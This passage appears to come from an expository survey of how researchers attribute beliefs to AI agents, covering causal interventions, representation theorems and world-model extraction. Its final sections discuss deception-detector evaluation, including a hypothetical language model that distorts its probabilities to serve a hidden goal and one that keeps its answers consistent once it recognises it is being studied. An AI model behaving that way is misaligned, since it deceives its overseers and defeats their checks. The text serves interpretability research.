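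The proof begins by choosing φ so that each coordinate alone identifies the full activation vector. This is possible because the inputs produce only countably many vectors, and there are uncountably many real numbers to label them with. The coordinate assigned to n then labels the whole history, so n or any other variable could be read from it with the right lookup table.

A swap now combines one label from the source history with other labels from the base history. No ordinary input produces this combination, so φ⁻¹ is not yet defined on it. But the combination identifies both histories, and these determine the algorithm's answer. The proof therefore assigns the combination an activation vector that makes the network give that answer and that the network never reaches without a swap. The third premise guarantees that such vectors exist, and there are uncountably many, so each combination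 can have its own.

In the tiger swap above, the map would assign the combination to any unused vector that makes the agent listen. If the supposed algorithm had predicted opening a door, the map would have assigned the same combination to a vector that makes the agent open that door. All the information about counting is in the map. The network needs only some activation vector for each action, so a perfect IIA would not show that it contains a counter.

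A proof that a map exists does not show that training can find one, so Sutter and colleagues tested this too. In one task, a sentence introduces two people, one of them gives something away, and a language model must name the recipient. The supposed algorithm stores whether the giver was introduced first or second, then outputs the other name. The test used models from the open Pythia family, with 31 million to 410 million parameters, and only the two largest learned the task. Using an invertible neural network as the map, the researchers aligned the algorithm to models of every size, although less accurately for the two small models after full training. When the language models had random weights, the alignment was perfect at every size.

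These results go beyond the theorem in one respect, since it assumes that the network solves the task, but fall short of it in another. On a separate task, which asks whether two pairs of vectors match in the same way, one supposed algorithm copies the first vector and does everything else in a single step. IIA for this algorithm stayed near 50% under every map the experimenters trained. They attribute this to the map's limited capacity, because the network's activations seemed to contain the vector.

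### Why a linear map blocks the proof

If φ is linear, one fixed matrix P determines the result of every swap:

h_swapped = h_base + P(h_source − h_base)

The proof depends on choosing a destination for each combination separately, which this formula doesn't allow. For a layer with d neurons, the matrix P has at most d² adjustable numbers, however many pairs of histories the researcher tests. If a single P works for far more pairs than it could have been fitted to individually, the regularity probably comes from the network.

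But restricting φ to linear maps assumes the linear representation hypothesis, that the network stores each variable in its own set of linear directions. A network could use its count without satisfying this hypothesis. Suppose one unit stores n × t, where t is the number of growls heard so far, and another stores t. The later layers divide the first by the second to get n. After a left and a right growl, the units hold (0, 2). After a single left growl, they hold (1, 1). Swapping the first unit from the second history into the first gives (1, 2), from which the later layers compute a count of ½. One more left growl raises this to 1½, so the agent keeps listening, although the algorithm predicts that it will open a door. No linear map works for all pairs of histories, even though the agent acts on n.

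So a researcher may miss a variable the agent uses by allowing only linear maps, or find one that isn't there by allowing any map. Sutter and colleagues refer to this dilemma in their paper's title. Their results somewhat favour linear maps. In the 410-million-parameter model, linear IIA rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, while a sufficiently complex map gave near-perfect IIA from the start. Sutter and colleagues find it natural to take this as support for linear encoding but admit they can't justify the inference formally. Linear IIA also sometimes exceeded the model's own accuracy, which suggests that even a linear map can learn part of the task.

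### Making the test harder to pass

One response is to report IIA for a range of maps instead of choosing one. In the same 410-million-parameter model, simpler maps reached perfect IIA only later in training, so the complexity a map needs seems to reflect what the network has learned. Comparing the network with a randomly initialised one serves the same purpose here as it does for probes. Neither method gives a threshold for when a map is too complex.

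Testing on new kinds of intervention is more demanding. When Sutter and colleagues used different names in the training and test sentences, IIA on the test sentences was low. The perfect scores on new sentences had therefore depended on familiar names. For a tiger agent, one could train the map on short histories and test it on longer ones, or hold out all swaps between two particular counts for testing. A map that only pairs known combinations with known answers should fail these tests.

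*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, recommends combining several kinds of evidence instead of relying on swaps alone. Restoring an internal state should restore the behaviour, and removing it should destroy the behaviour. A simpler replacement circuit should preserve the behaviour, and the effects should carry over to held-out examples. These tests would quickly expose the map from the proof, because that map doesn't predict what happens when a researcher deletes a component or replaces it with a simple counter. The text also warns that a network may have several circuits for one behaviour, so removing one might have no effect.

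Geiger and colleagues defend causal abstraction as an account of what it means for any physical system, including a brain, to carry out a computation. Early accounts required only a mapping under which the system's changes of state matched the computation's. Philosophers objected that such mappings were too easy to find, and Chalmers responded by requiring a match between causally related parts. Causal abstraction makes that requirement precise, but the theorem shows that the requirement is still too easy to meet if any mapping is allowed.

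One of their examples shows why the choice of mapping matters. A circuit with four binary inputs computes D₁, which records whether the first two inputs match, and separately computes the final answer D₂ from all four. The output copies D₂, so D₁ has no effect on it. Define B as 1 if D₁ equals D₂ and 0 otherwise. The output is then 1 exactly when D₁ equals B, so in a model with D₁ and B as its variables, the output depends on D₁. But changing D₁ while holding B fixed also changes D₂. In the same way, a belief that has no effect on an agent's actions could appear to guide them.

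Requiring each variable to have its own separate part of the circuit rules out this redescription, since D₁ and B overlap, and so does requiring a linear map. Geiger and colleagues don't treat either rule as the whole answer, and argue that the best way to pursue questions about admissible mappings is through generalisation and prediction. By that standard, the map in the proof explains nothing, because it gives no predictions for pairs of histories outside its table. This is a reasonable defence of the theory, although it leaves researchers to decide how much generalisation is enough.

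### Comparing networks without naming the algorithm

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, ask whether two networks work in the same way, without first specifying how they work. In their paper, an interpretation is a high-level algorithm that describes a network. Two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. They are approximately equivalent if every implementation of either one is less than some chosen distance ε from an implementation of the other.

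Nobody can list every implementation, so Sun and Toneva use a sampling test called Congruity. To compare networks X and Y, they make a variant of X by altering components that don't affect X's behaviour on the task, then check whether linear maps translate X's activations into the variant's more accurately than into Y's. They repeat this with many variants and with X and Y exchanged. The score is 0 if the variant is always closer than the other network, and 1 if it is closer only half the time, because the other network is then no easier to tell apart than a variant.

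They first tested congruity on transformers that check whether ten numbers are a permutation of 1 to 10. They wrote six solutions by hand, four based on sorting and two on counting, and generated 100 networks for each. Networks with the same solution scored high. The average was 0.43 among the sorting solutions and 0.01 between sorting and counting, so congruity also reflected broad similarity between solutions. For the task of naming a recipient, earlier researchers had found one circuit in GPT-2 models and a different one in Pythia models. Congruity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them.

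The permutation result is more convincing because the networks for each solution varied in architecture. In the other experiment, every comparison between different circuits also compared different model families, so the low score could reflect some other difference between GPT-2 and Pythia. The method also requires the researcher to know which components are irrelevant to the task, which in this case was known from the earlier circuit studies.

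Sun and Toneva prove upper and lower bounds that connect the similarity of activations to the equivalence of interpretations. The upper bound grows with the variety of networks that count as implementations, and that variety depends on which alignment maps are allowed. They cite a theorem by Sutter and colleagues for the extreme case, in which every map is allowed. Almost any network then implements any algorithm, so the comparison means little.

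For beliefs, the test could help show that a large agent keeps track of its world in the same way as a small one that researchers already understand. But like a linear probe, it would not reveal how confident either agent is.

### Activations the network never reaches

A swap can produce a state that no history would. For example, the network that counts left and right growls separately might have a base history of one left growl and a source history of one left and one right. Replacing the base's L − R with the source's gives L − R = 0 but leaves L + R = 1, so each unit holds a count of 0.5. This doesn't matter if later layers use only L − R, but if they respond to fractional counts in some other way, the agent's next action doesn't show how it normally works.

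*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that it is hard to intervene on a network without moving its activations outside their natural distribution. For example, if the natural activations of two neurons fill a disc, a swap that takes the first value from the rightmost point and the second from the topmost gives a point √2 times the radius from the centre, outside the disc. The paper proves that swapping individual coordinates eventually leaves the natural region unless that region is a box aligned with the coordinates. It also tests three common methods on real networks, including a version of DAS on a 7-billion-parameter language model, and finds that all three moved activations away from their natural distribution.

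Whether this matters depends on what the later layers do. Grant and colleagues construct a small network in which a positive score means class A. Natural inputs from class A activate the first or second of three hidden units, and no natural input activates the third. They then add the average difference between the classes to inputs from class B, a common way of changing what a network represents. For one of the two class B inputs, the score rises from 0 to 0.5, entirely because of the third unit. The intervention changes the answer as intended, but through a pathway the network never uses on natural inputs.

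Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested how well researchers could detect such cases in language models. They planted hidden pathways in four models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the models behaved as before. After each intervention, they switched the pathways off. If a successful intervention then failed, it had worked through the wrong mechanism.

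Measuring how far the altered activations lay from natural ones did not separate wrong-mechanism successes from genuine ones. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", two standard distance measures rated the wrong-mechanism successes as farther from natural activations only 21% to 46% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The misleading interventions were, if anything, closer to natural activations. A better test holds each later neuron within the range it shows on ordinary prompts with the same answer, and measures how much of the model's preference for that answer disappears. This test worked well when individual neurons in the hidden pathway left their natural ranges, but became unreliable in the three larger models when the pathway consisted of an unusual combination of individually ordinary values.

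DAS was especially prone to the problem. On the same task, in models with planted pathways that could be detected from individual neurons, 81% to 100% of its successes depended mainly on those pathways. DAS searches for whatever produces the right output, and a hidden pathway can do that just as well as a real variable. Adding a penalty for unnatural activity in later layers reduced that share in GPT-2 from nearly all to under 5%. Grant and colleagues use a related penalty, which pulls each swapped state towards the average of natural states with the intended values. In the 7-billion-parameter model it reduced the divergence without lowering IIA, but they warn that a hidden pathway may still be active when the divergence is smaller.

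Planted pathways show what could go wrong but don't measure how often it does. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, Liu and Chen found that at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on individual neurons outside their natural ranges. The figure was about 30% in one test of subject–verb agreement in Qwen2.5-7B, but for that test they had deliberately barred DAS from the directions most likely to carry the real variable. The low figures are reassuring about the more visible kind of hidden pathway, but the test detects another kind poorly, and how often models contain that kind remains an open question.

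This danger is also related to the triviality theorem, whose proof maps swapped states to activations that the network never reaches without a swap. Requiring swapped states to match those that occur naturally would block that step.

### Interpreting the result of a swap

Swaps that succeed on new kinds of history, with a simple map and natural activations, are good evidence that the agent's actions depend on the swapped component as the algorithm describes. In the tiger problem, this would rule out the idle copy, but it would not establish how confident the agent is, since agents with different beliefs can act on the count in the same way.

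Success also does not show that the component is a belief. An agent might store an intention, such as "open the right-hand door after one more left growl", and swapping that would change its actions just as the counter predicts. If the agent also predicts growls, we can tell the two apart. Changing a belief from n = 1 to n = −1 should lower the predicted probability of a left growl from 0.745 to 0.255, while changing only the intention should not affect it.

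A failed swap is harder to interpret. If the output changes, but not as the algorithm predicts, the component affects the output, but either the supposed variable or the map is wrong. The agent that stores n × t would fail this way under a linear map. If the output doesn't change, the component may be unused, or the network may be using a second copy instead. A language-model agent could also recompute the belief from its transcript after the swap. To test for this, the researcher would have to change the belief at every later point where the model could reconstruct it, or block the model's access to the earlier text.

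## Inferring beliefs from behaviour alone

Probes and swaps require access to an agent's activations, but an outside observer often has only a record of what the agent did in different situations. Philosophers and economists have long studied how much an observer can infer about beliefs from such a record, and the answer depends on what the observer assumes about the agent's goals. In some recent theorems about AI agents, the observer sets those goals. The observer can then recover the agent's knowledge of how the world works, but an agent can have that knowledge without any belief about the world's present state.

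### The same choices from different beliefs

The philosopher Frank Ramsey argued in 1926 that bets can measure belief. In the simplest version, someone who will pay at most 80 pence for a ticket worth £1 if it rains believes to degree 0.8 that it will rain. Since a pound matters more to some people than to others, Ramsey started with a test that does not depend on money. Suppose a person prefers A to B, and cares how a coin lands only because it decides which one they get. If they are indifferent between "A on heads, B on tails" and "B on heads, A on tails", they believe to degree one half that the coin will land heads. Ramsey could then use such coins to measure how much the person values other things, and use those values to measure other beliefs.

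In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage proved the best-known representation theorem: if a person's preferences among all possible acts satisfy certain axioms, the person chooses as if maximising expected utility under a single probability distribution. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, note that most current AI systems do not satisfy these axioms, and that the theorem requires a ranking of all acts, whereas a policy reveals only the agent's top choice. They add that the theorem implies nothing about whether the agent has learned anything true. For example, an observer could interpret an agent that acts at random as having a detailed model of the world and a utility function that makes every outcome equally good.

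Even a perfectly rational agent's choices fit more than one belief. Suppose a prize lies behind one of two doors, and an empty room is worth nothing. One agent gives the left door a probability of 0.8 and the right door 0.2, and values the prize at 1 if it is on the left and 3 if it is on the right. Its expected values are 0.8 for the left door and 0.6 for the right. Another agent gives each door a probability of 0.5 and values the prize at 1.6 on the left and 1.2 on the right. Its expected values are the same, so both agents choose the left door despite their different beliefs.

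The trick is to multiply the probability of each state s by some weight w(s) and divide the utility of everything that happens in that state by the same weight. Here w is 0.625 for "left" and 2.5 for "right". One might hope that further evidence would separate the two agents, but it doesn't. Bayes' rule multiplies both agents' probabilities for a state by the same likelihood, so the weights carry over. If the first agent's belief after some evidence is b(s), the second agent's is

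b′(s) = w(s) b(s) ÷ Z, where Z = Σₛ w(s) b(s)

The weights cancel when we multiply by the second agent's utilities, so each of its expected values is the first agent's divided by Z. Z is the same for every action, so both agents always rank their actions in the same order. For example, suppose they find a clue that is three times as likely if the prize is on the right. The first agent's belief in "left" becomes 0.571 and the second's becomes 0.25. The expected values of left and right are now 0.571 and 1.286 for the first agent and 0.4 and 0.9 for the second, so both switch to the right-hand door. The second agent behaves throughout like one that started with a different prior.

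The argument also covers decisions about when to look for more clues, if we divide the penalty for looking by the same weights. But the argument only holds if the hidden state stays fixed. If the prize switches doors with probability 0.1 before the agents see any clue, their beliefs in "left" become 0.74 and 0.5. The first agent now prefers the right-hand door, by 0.78 to 0.74, while the second still prefers the left, by 0.8 to 0.6. To keep the two indistinguishable, the observer would also have to attribute to the second agent a different belief about how the prize moves.

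Savage's theorem gives a unique belief because it represents the agent as valuing each outcome the same in every state. Suppose we pay both agents one coin for a correct guess. If a coin is worth the same to them wherever the prize is, the first agent will guess "left" and the second, which thinks both sides equally likely, will be indifferent. But if the second agent values a coin at 1.6 when the prize is on the left and 0.4 when it is on the right, its expected values are 0.8 for "left" and 0.2 for "right", so it also prefers "left". The agents' choices can't rule this out, so the observer has to assume that a coin's value is constant. This assumption is usually reasonable for coins but would be wrong for an umbrella, which is worth more in the rain.

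### Interpretation maps

An observer who knows how the agent's internal state changes can require more of an attributed belief than that it fits the agent's choices. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, develop this idea from earlier work with McGregor. An interpretation map ψ assigns to each internal state m of a machine a probability distribution over some hidden variable. The observer also supplies a model κ, where κ(h′, i | h, a) is the probability that the hidden variable moves from h to h′ and produces input i when the machine takes action a. The map is consistent if, whenever input i takes the machine from m to m′,

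ψ(h′ | m′) = Σₕ κ(h′, i | h, a) ψ(h | m) ÷ Pr(i | m)

This is Bayes' rule with the observer's κ in place of the true probabilities. The κ doesn't have to match the real environment, because Biehl and Virgo are asking whether the machine's supposed reasoning is consistent, not whether it is correct.

We can apply the condition to agents that only listen for the tiger, starting from 0.5.

| What the machine remembers | Model supplied by the observer | Belief in "left" after one left growl | Consistent? |
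|---|---|---|---|
| Left growls minus right growls | The tiger stays put and growls are 85% reliable | 0.85 | Yes |
| Left growls minus right growls | The tiger stays put and growls are 65% reliable | 0.65 | Yes |
| The latest growl only | The tiger stays put and growls are 85% reliable | 0.85 | No |
| The latest growl only | The tiger picks a side at random before each growl, and growls are 85% reliable | 0.85 | Yes |
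| Anything at all | The tiger stays put and growls carry no information | 0.5 | Yes |

The condition rules out some interpretations. In the third row, a second left growl should raise the belief to 0.970, but the machine stays in the same state, so the interpretation fails. The observer can avoid this failure by changing the model, as in the next row, where forgetting the older growls is correct. The interpretation in the last row works for any machine because the belief never has to change. A machine that records its whole history also fits any model the observer chooses, because each history can be assigned its own posterior. This resembles the result that unrestricted alignment maps can match a network to any algorithm.

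Biehl and Virgo add a goal to make the machine an agent. A machine can be interpreted as solving a POMDP if it has a consistent interpretation map and its action in each state is optimal for the belief assigned to that state. They show that such machines exist by building one from a problem that Sondik solved in 1978. The machine's state is a number between 0 and 1, and it takes one action if the number is below 0.1188 and another otherwise.

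The extra condition rules out the unchanging belief in the last row of the table for any machine that acts differently in different states, because equal beliefs require equal actions. But it still allows a different trivial interpretation of every deterministic machine. In this interpretation, the hidden variable is an exact copy of the machine's own state, and the reward is 1 for doing whatever the machine does in that state and 0 for anything else. The machine is then certain of the hidden variable, always right about it, and always optimal.

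An attributed belief is therefore informative about the machine only if the observer has independent reasons for choosing the hidden variable, the model and the rewards. Under that condition, the belief can be fully determined. In the tiger problem, it must be 0.5 after a door opens, and Bayes' rule then fixes it after every sequence of growls until the next door opens. Without a prescribed model, even a doorstop satisfies the definition. The definition also requires exact Bayesian updating, which makes it too strict for most trained agents, because a network that only approximates Bayes' rule would fail it, however close the approximation.

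### The good regulator theorem

The doorstop example comes from *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025), which tries to repair a famous claim. Conant and Ashby claimed in the title of a 1970 paper that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Richens and colleagues object that Conant and Ashby proved only that the regulator's policy must be deterministic, even under strong assumptions, and such a policy might take the same action in every state. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues replace the claim with one that they can prove for all regulators, although so far only in deterministic systems.

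A belief here is a set of possible environment states, without probabilities. The observer first chooses a "good set", which contains the combinations of agent state and environment state in which the agent's goal is met. The agent is a good regulator if the good set has a non-empty subset R that is closed, meaning that the combined system stays in R once it is there. The belief attributed to the agent in state x is the set of all environment states that R pairs with x.

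Suppose a thermostat should keep a room between 19 and 25 degrees. The temperature rises by one degree per step when the heater is on and falls by one when it is off. After each step, the thermostat turns the heater on at 20 degrees or below, turns it off at 22 or above, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. Once running, the system cycles through (on, 20), (on, 21), (off, 22) and (off, 21). If the observer chooses these four combinations as R, the thermostat "believes" that the temperature is 20 or 21 when the heater is on, and 21 or 22 when it is off.

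These beliefs update properly. With the heater on, a temperature of 20 or 21 degrees rises to 21 or 22. If the sensor then signals 22 or above, the temperature must be 22, which is included in the belief for "off". If it gives no signal, the temperature must be 21, and the thermostat returns to the belief "20 or 21". Virgo and colleagues allow this loss of information because a reasoner may forget what it does not need.

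Their theorem is that, for a given good set and R, the agent is a good regulator exactly when the attributed beliefs update consistently in this sense, are non-empty in at least one state, and never include an environment state in which the goal fails. The proof is short because R and the belief map are the same list of pairs, arranged differently.

R is usually not unique, so the beliefs aren't either. The largest possible R for this thermostat gives beliefs of "19 to 24" when the heater is on and "20 to 25" when it is off, although the thermostat and the room have not changed. Virgo and colleagues accept this and treat the model as part of a stance that the observer takes towards the system, but they hold that the patterns that make the stance possible are real. They also accept that the model may be trivial. A doorstop has a single state, so its belief is the same set whatever happens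 to the door. A detective who eliminates suspects would have beliefs that change with the evidence. The theorem covers both cases but does not measure how far a system's model is from being trivial.

### Extracting a model of the world

Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind ask what an agent must have learned about its true environment to be good at many tasks. Their theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states, all visible to the agent, and that the agent has at least two actions. It also assumes that every state can be reached from every other and that the transition probabilities do not change.

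The agent chooses its actions deterministically, given a goal and the history so far. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as "reach the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher in the next step", or a choice between several such sequences. Its depth is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. For every goal of depth up to n, the agent's probability of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the highest achievable probability, so δ is the largest fraction by which the agent may fall short of that optimum.

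The observer recovers the transition probabilities by offering the agent either-or goals. Suppose a robot can pull a lever that opens a gate with probability 0.7. The observer asks it to return to the lever, pull it ten times, and make the gate open either at most r times or more than r times. The robot's first move commits it to one of these goals. The chance of at most six openings is 0.350, and the chance of at most seven is 0.617. An optimal robot therefore chooses "more than r" up to r = 6 and switches to "at most r" at r = 7. The observer can infer from this switch alone, without seeing the robot pull the lever, that the gate opens with a probability between about 0.65 and 0.74.

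With longer goals the estimate improves. If P is the true probability of a transition and P̂ is the estimate, then

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

For a transition probability P = 0.7 and an agent that gives up at most 10% of the possible success (δ = 0.1), the error is at most 0.069 at depth 100 and 0.007 at depth 10,000. Even an agent that gives up 90% of the possible success at depth 10,000 must have learned the probability to within about 0.02. The probabilities of rare events are harder to recover. For P = 0.01 and δ = 0.1, the bound at depth 100 is 0.015, which is larger than the probability itself. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent pursues only immediate outcomes, even its optimal choices give no information about the transition probabilities. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but it can choose correctly without knowing the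 probability.

This approach mostly avoids the rescaling problem because the observer sets the goal, and success counts the same however the agent achieves it. Suppose that, unknown to the observer, the robot values success through many openings twice as much as success through few. With ten pulls, it would switch at r = 8 instead of 7, and the observer would estimate 0.8. With 1,000 pulls, the same preference would shift the estimate by only about 0.006, because a slight change in r then makes one option much more likely than the other. Goals with many pulls therefore limit the error that a moderate hidden preference can cause, but they don't help if the robot ignores the assigned goal altogether.

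Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to any of them. The extracted models were still accurate on average, and their error fell as agents became able to handle deeper goals, at roughly the rate in the formula. The theorem's requirement of competence at every goal may therefore matter less in practice, at least in environments this small.

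### Knowing the world without knowing where one is

The procedure recovers a transition model, a fixed list of how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. A belief state describes which state the world is likely to be in now, and it changes with every observation. In the tiger problem, a transition and observation model would include the 85% reliability of growls, but not the 0.970 probability that the tiger is on one side after two more growls from that side than the other. An observer could compute 0.970 from the model and the history, but the agent might have forgotten the growls.

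The original theorem does not cover this case, since it assumes the agent sees the whole state. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes that assumption and also allows the agent to act at random. Allowing randomness requires δ to be below ½, because an agent that tosses a coin between the two options always achieves at least half of the best possible success, and its choices reveal nothing. Below that limit, the observer looks for the value of r at which one first move becomes more likely than the other. With 100 trials and P = 0.7, the new bound on the error is 0.074 for δ = 0.1 and about 0.16 for δ = 0.49.

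Under partial observability, the theorem applies even to a robot with no working sensors, for which all states look the same. Cifuentes calls this counterintuitive but explains that the goals have no time limit, so a robot that wanders at random will eventually reach the lever and pull it the required number of times. The robot only has to choose the likelier option with its first move, which requires the probability that the gate opens. After that it can forget everything, and it can even achieve its goal without knowing that it has done so.

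This robot contains an accurate model of the lever in the theorem's sense, but has no real belief about where it is. Cifuentes expects that a penalty for delay might make the theorem false. Cifuentes also notes that if goals refer only to what the agent observes, an agent without sensors need not know anything about the world.

In another result, Cifuentes shows that much simpler goals can be enough. Given a choice between the gate opening three times in a row and staying shut once, an optimal agent chooses the three openings, which have a probability of 0.343 against 0.3. When the choice is between four openings in a row and staying shut once, it chooses staying shut, because four openings have a probability of only 0.240. These two choices already place the probability that the gate opens between 0.68 and 0.72.

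None of this shows that the agent uses a model. Richens and colleagues say they prove that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent plans with it. A table listing the right action for every goal and history would meet their conditions, even though no part of it predicts anything. The observer's algorithm, not the agent, would derive probabilities from the table.

However, their proof also yields a version that comes closer to belief. Suppose the agent has some model of the world, true or false, and its choices are nearly optimal according to that model. The same procedure then recovers the agent's own model instead of the true one. If a robot wrongly thought the gate opened 90% of the time, it would switch at r = 9, and the observer would learn of its mistake. This version needs much weaker rationality assumptions than Savage's theorem, but it assumes that the agent has a model, which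 the original version was meant to prove.

### Predictions outside the training environment

A transition model describes the environment as it is, so it may not determine what the agent expects if someone changes that environment. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, ask how far an observer can predict an agent's decisions after such a change. They make the generous assumptions that the agent maximises a known utility and correctly predicts the effects of each of its decisions in the training environment.

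In Bellot and colleagues' main example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, and the outcome also depends on the patient's blood pressure. In the data, 40% of patients recover with treatment A and 60% with treatment B. Suppose a second drug fixes every patient's blood pressure at one of its two values. The researchers construct two causal models that agree on all the existing data. Under one, A would help 20% of these patients and B would help 80%. Under the other, A would help 80% and B would help 40%. The AI might have learned either model, so the observer cannot tell which treatment it will choose.

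The AI's expected advantage from B over A can be anywhere between −0.4 and 0.8 across all models that fit the data. The range grows if the observer is also unsure what the AI values. For example, if the AI pursues its own notion of health, which agrees with the recorded outcome in at least 90% of the cases recorded as healthy, the advantage can be anywhere between −0.64 and 0.82.

Bellot and colleagues prove when an observer can use an AI's past behaviour to rule out a decision it might make after its environment changes. This is generally easier if the change imposes a condition that was already common in training. If the AI learns that something about the environment has changed, but not what, its past behaviour rules out no decisions. They prove a similar limit for beliefs about fairness, meaning whether the AI believes that an outcome would have been different if a patient had belonged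 to another group. Every pattern of behaviour is compatible with the AI believing that it would have made no difference, and also with beliefs far from that. An observer who has only the AI's behaviour and its results can therefore never show that the AI thinks its decisions are unfair.

These limits are consistent with the extraction theorem. The theorem assumes an agent that is competent at many goals in one environment, and it recovers that environment's transition probabilities. Predicting the effect of a new drug requires causal knowledge that those probabilities do not contain.

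Experiments with the video game Pong suggest that how much an agent must know also depends on how general it is. In *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) reproduced five agents that learn a world model and train their policies on imagined games. They then froze each world model, trained a new policy from scratch inside it, and tested that policy in the real game, where scores run from −21 to 21.

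| Agent | Score of the original policy | Score of a new policy trained in the frozen model |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −5.5 | −20.9 |
| DIAMOND | 19.7 | −9.6 |
| TWISTER | 17.7 | −13.3 |
| Simulus | 20.8 | −11.6 |
| STORM | 18.7 | −21.0 |

When Lu and colleagues let an independently trained player control the paddle inside the frozen models, balls vanished, reversed direction for no reason or bounced wrongly. For each of the four agents tested, the retrained policies did worse than the originals in 22 to 26 of the benchmark's 26 Atari games.

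One explanation is that the world model only has to be accurate near the situations the current policy encounters, since training keeps correcting it with real games. Lu and colleagues tested this by freezing the world models partway through training while the policies continued to learn. DreamerV3 and DIAMOND got worse but Simulus did not, so the explanation is at best partial. Lu and colleagues trained each original agent only once, so individual scores are uncertain, but a drop of about 29 points or more in four of the five agents is unlikely to be due to chance.

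The extraction theorem does not cover Pong agents, because they pursue a single goal. It is also about information in the policy, whereas the world model that Lu and colleagues tested is a separate component. Still, an observer might see an agent win at Pong 20 times in a row and conclude that it can predict the ball's path in any rally. That conclusion would be wrong about the component that the agent's designers call a world model.

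### One number behind sixteen answers

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) treat the question as one of prediction. If a model acts as if it held a degree of belief about something, a single number should predict its answers to many different questions about that thing.

The researchers used three kinds of case, with 500 cases of each. In the first, the language model was given a patient's data, and the unknown was whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, it was given part of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to work out who among them is secretly a werewolf, and the unknown was whether a certain player was one. In the third, it was given the description of a social science experiment, and the unknown was which of two conditions would produce the higher average. The researchers gave the model 16 prompts about each case. They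 asked for a probability in some prompts, in figures, in words or as a range, and for a decision in others, such as whether to test the patient.

Several of the decision prompts stated the stakes in three equivalent ways. The model might be told to act if the probability exceeded 33%, or that missing a case was twice as bad as a false alarm, or that it was taking a bet at 2 to 1. A rational agent should respond the same way to all three.

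Smolin and Wilder then fitted one hidden number z, between 0 and 1, for each case. Without restrictions this would prove nothing, because a single real number has enough digits to encode all 16 answers. They therefore required the answers to be independent of each other once z is known, so z has to account for everything the answers have in common. They also required the chance of each decision to follow a smooth curve that only rises or only falls as z increases, with two adjustable numbers per prompt. Numerical probability answers had to scatter around z itself.

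The researchers tested the fit by estimating z for new cases from a model's probability answers and using it to predict the model's decisions, then doing the reverse. For highly capable models, R² was between 60% and 90%, and the concordance index was between 0.8 and 0.95. This index is the share of pairs of cases that the prediction puts in the right order, so guessing would score 0.5. Less capable models scored much lower. Their decisions tended to follow z, but weakly and with a lot of noise. The strongest models came close to acting whenever z passed a fixed threshold. Using two hidden numbers instead of one, or more flexible curves, did not detectably improve the predictions.

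In a harder test, the researchers fitted the curves on two ways of stating the stakes and predicted decisions under the third, or fitted them on two kinds of case and predicted decisions in the remaining kind. Here the thresholds came from the instructions. For the most capable models, R² stayed at roughly 0.6 to 0.8. This is the most convincing result in the study because the same number predicts choices that were not used to fit the curves.

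It is still unknown whether z has the right scale. In the main version, each decision prompt has its own fitted threshold, so adding a constant to the log-odds of every z and shifting every threshold to match leaves all predicted decisions the same. This is the same rescaling as in the example of the prize behind the door, where changing the belief in "left" from 0.8 to 0.5 subtracts 1.39 from its log-odds. The language model's numerical probability answers set the constant, so z is on the scale of those answers. If a model exaggerated every probability in the same way, and its fitted thresholds rose accordingly, z would be exaggerated too.

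### When the goals are hidden as well

Smolin and Wilder assign the stakes in their prompts, but an observer of a language model usually doesn't know what the model is trying to achieve. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) describe how this hampers research on deception, because a researcher can't label an answer as strategically deceptive without making claims about both the model's beliefs and its goals. They consider such claims difficult to make at best, and suspect that for current models there may sometimes be no fact that settles what a model believes or aims for.

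Different combinations of belief and goal can explain the same behaviour. Suppose a model gives one answer in an ordinary conversation and the opposite answer after a prompt that sets up a fictional scenario. The model may still believe the first answer and be lying when it gives the second. The prompt may instead have changed what the model believes, which makes the second answer sincere. Or the model may be playing a character, with no intention of misleading anyone.

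The high scores in Smolin and Wilder's study do not remove this difficulty. A language model whose goal is to have fewer patients tested for kidney disease could report half the odds it would otherwise give in every case, and recommend tests accordingly. A single number would then predict its reports and decisions very well, but would combine the model's expectations with its goal. High concordance shows that a model's outputs are coherent, which they can be even if the model is consistently deceptive.

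The objection is weaker when a model has no reason to favour one answer, which is probably true of most kidney cases in the study, or when the observer can vary the stakes. Smith and colleagues point out that researchers can place a language model in many closely related scenarios and see how its actions change, which is rarely possible with people or animals. They could ask the imagined model about the same patient when no test is on offer, or when only a low probability would lead to a test. A model that reports what it expects should give the same figure each time, while one that wants fewer tests has reason to change it. Like Ramsey, the researchers would be looking for a question whose answer the model does not care about in itself. This method fails if the model recognises that it is being studied and deliberately keeps its answers consistent.

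## When an internal state of a language model counts as a belief

The tiger problem has two hidden states and an exact posterior over them. A language model answers questions about cities, medicine and string theory, and nobody has a list of the hidden states behind all these questions or can compute the exact posterior for most of them. Researchers therefore usually take one sentence at a time and ask whether the model has an internal state that marks the sentence as true. The model's answer doesn't settle this, because a model can write a sentence and then act as if it were false.

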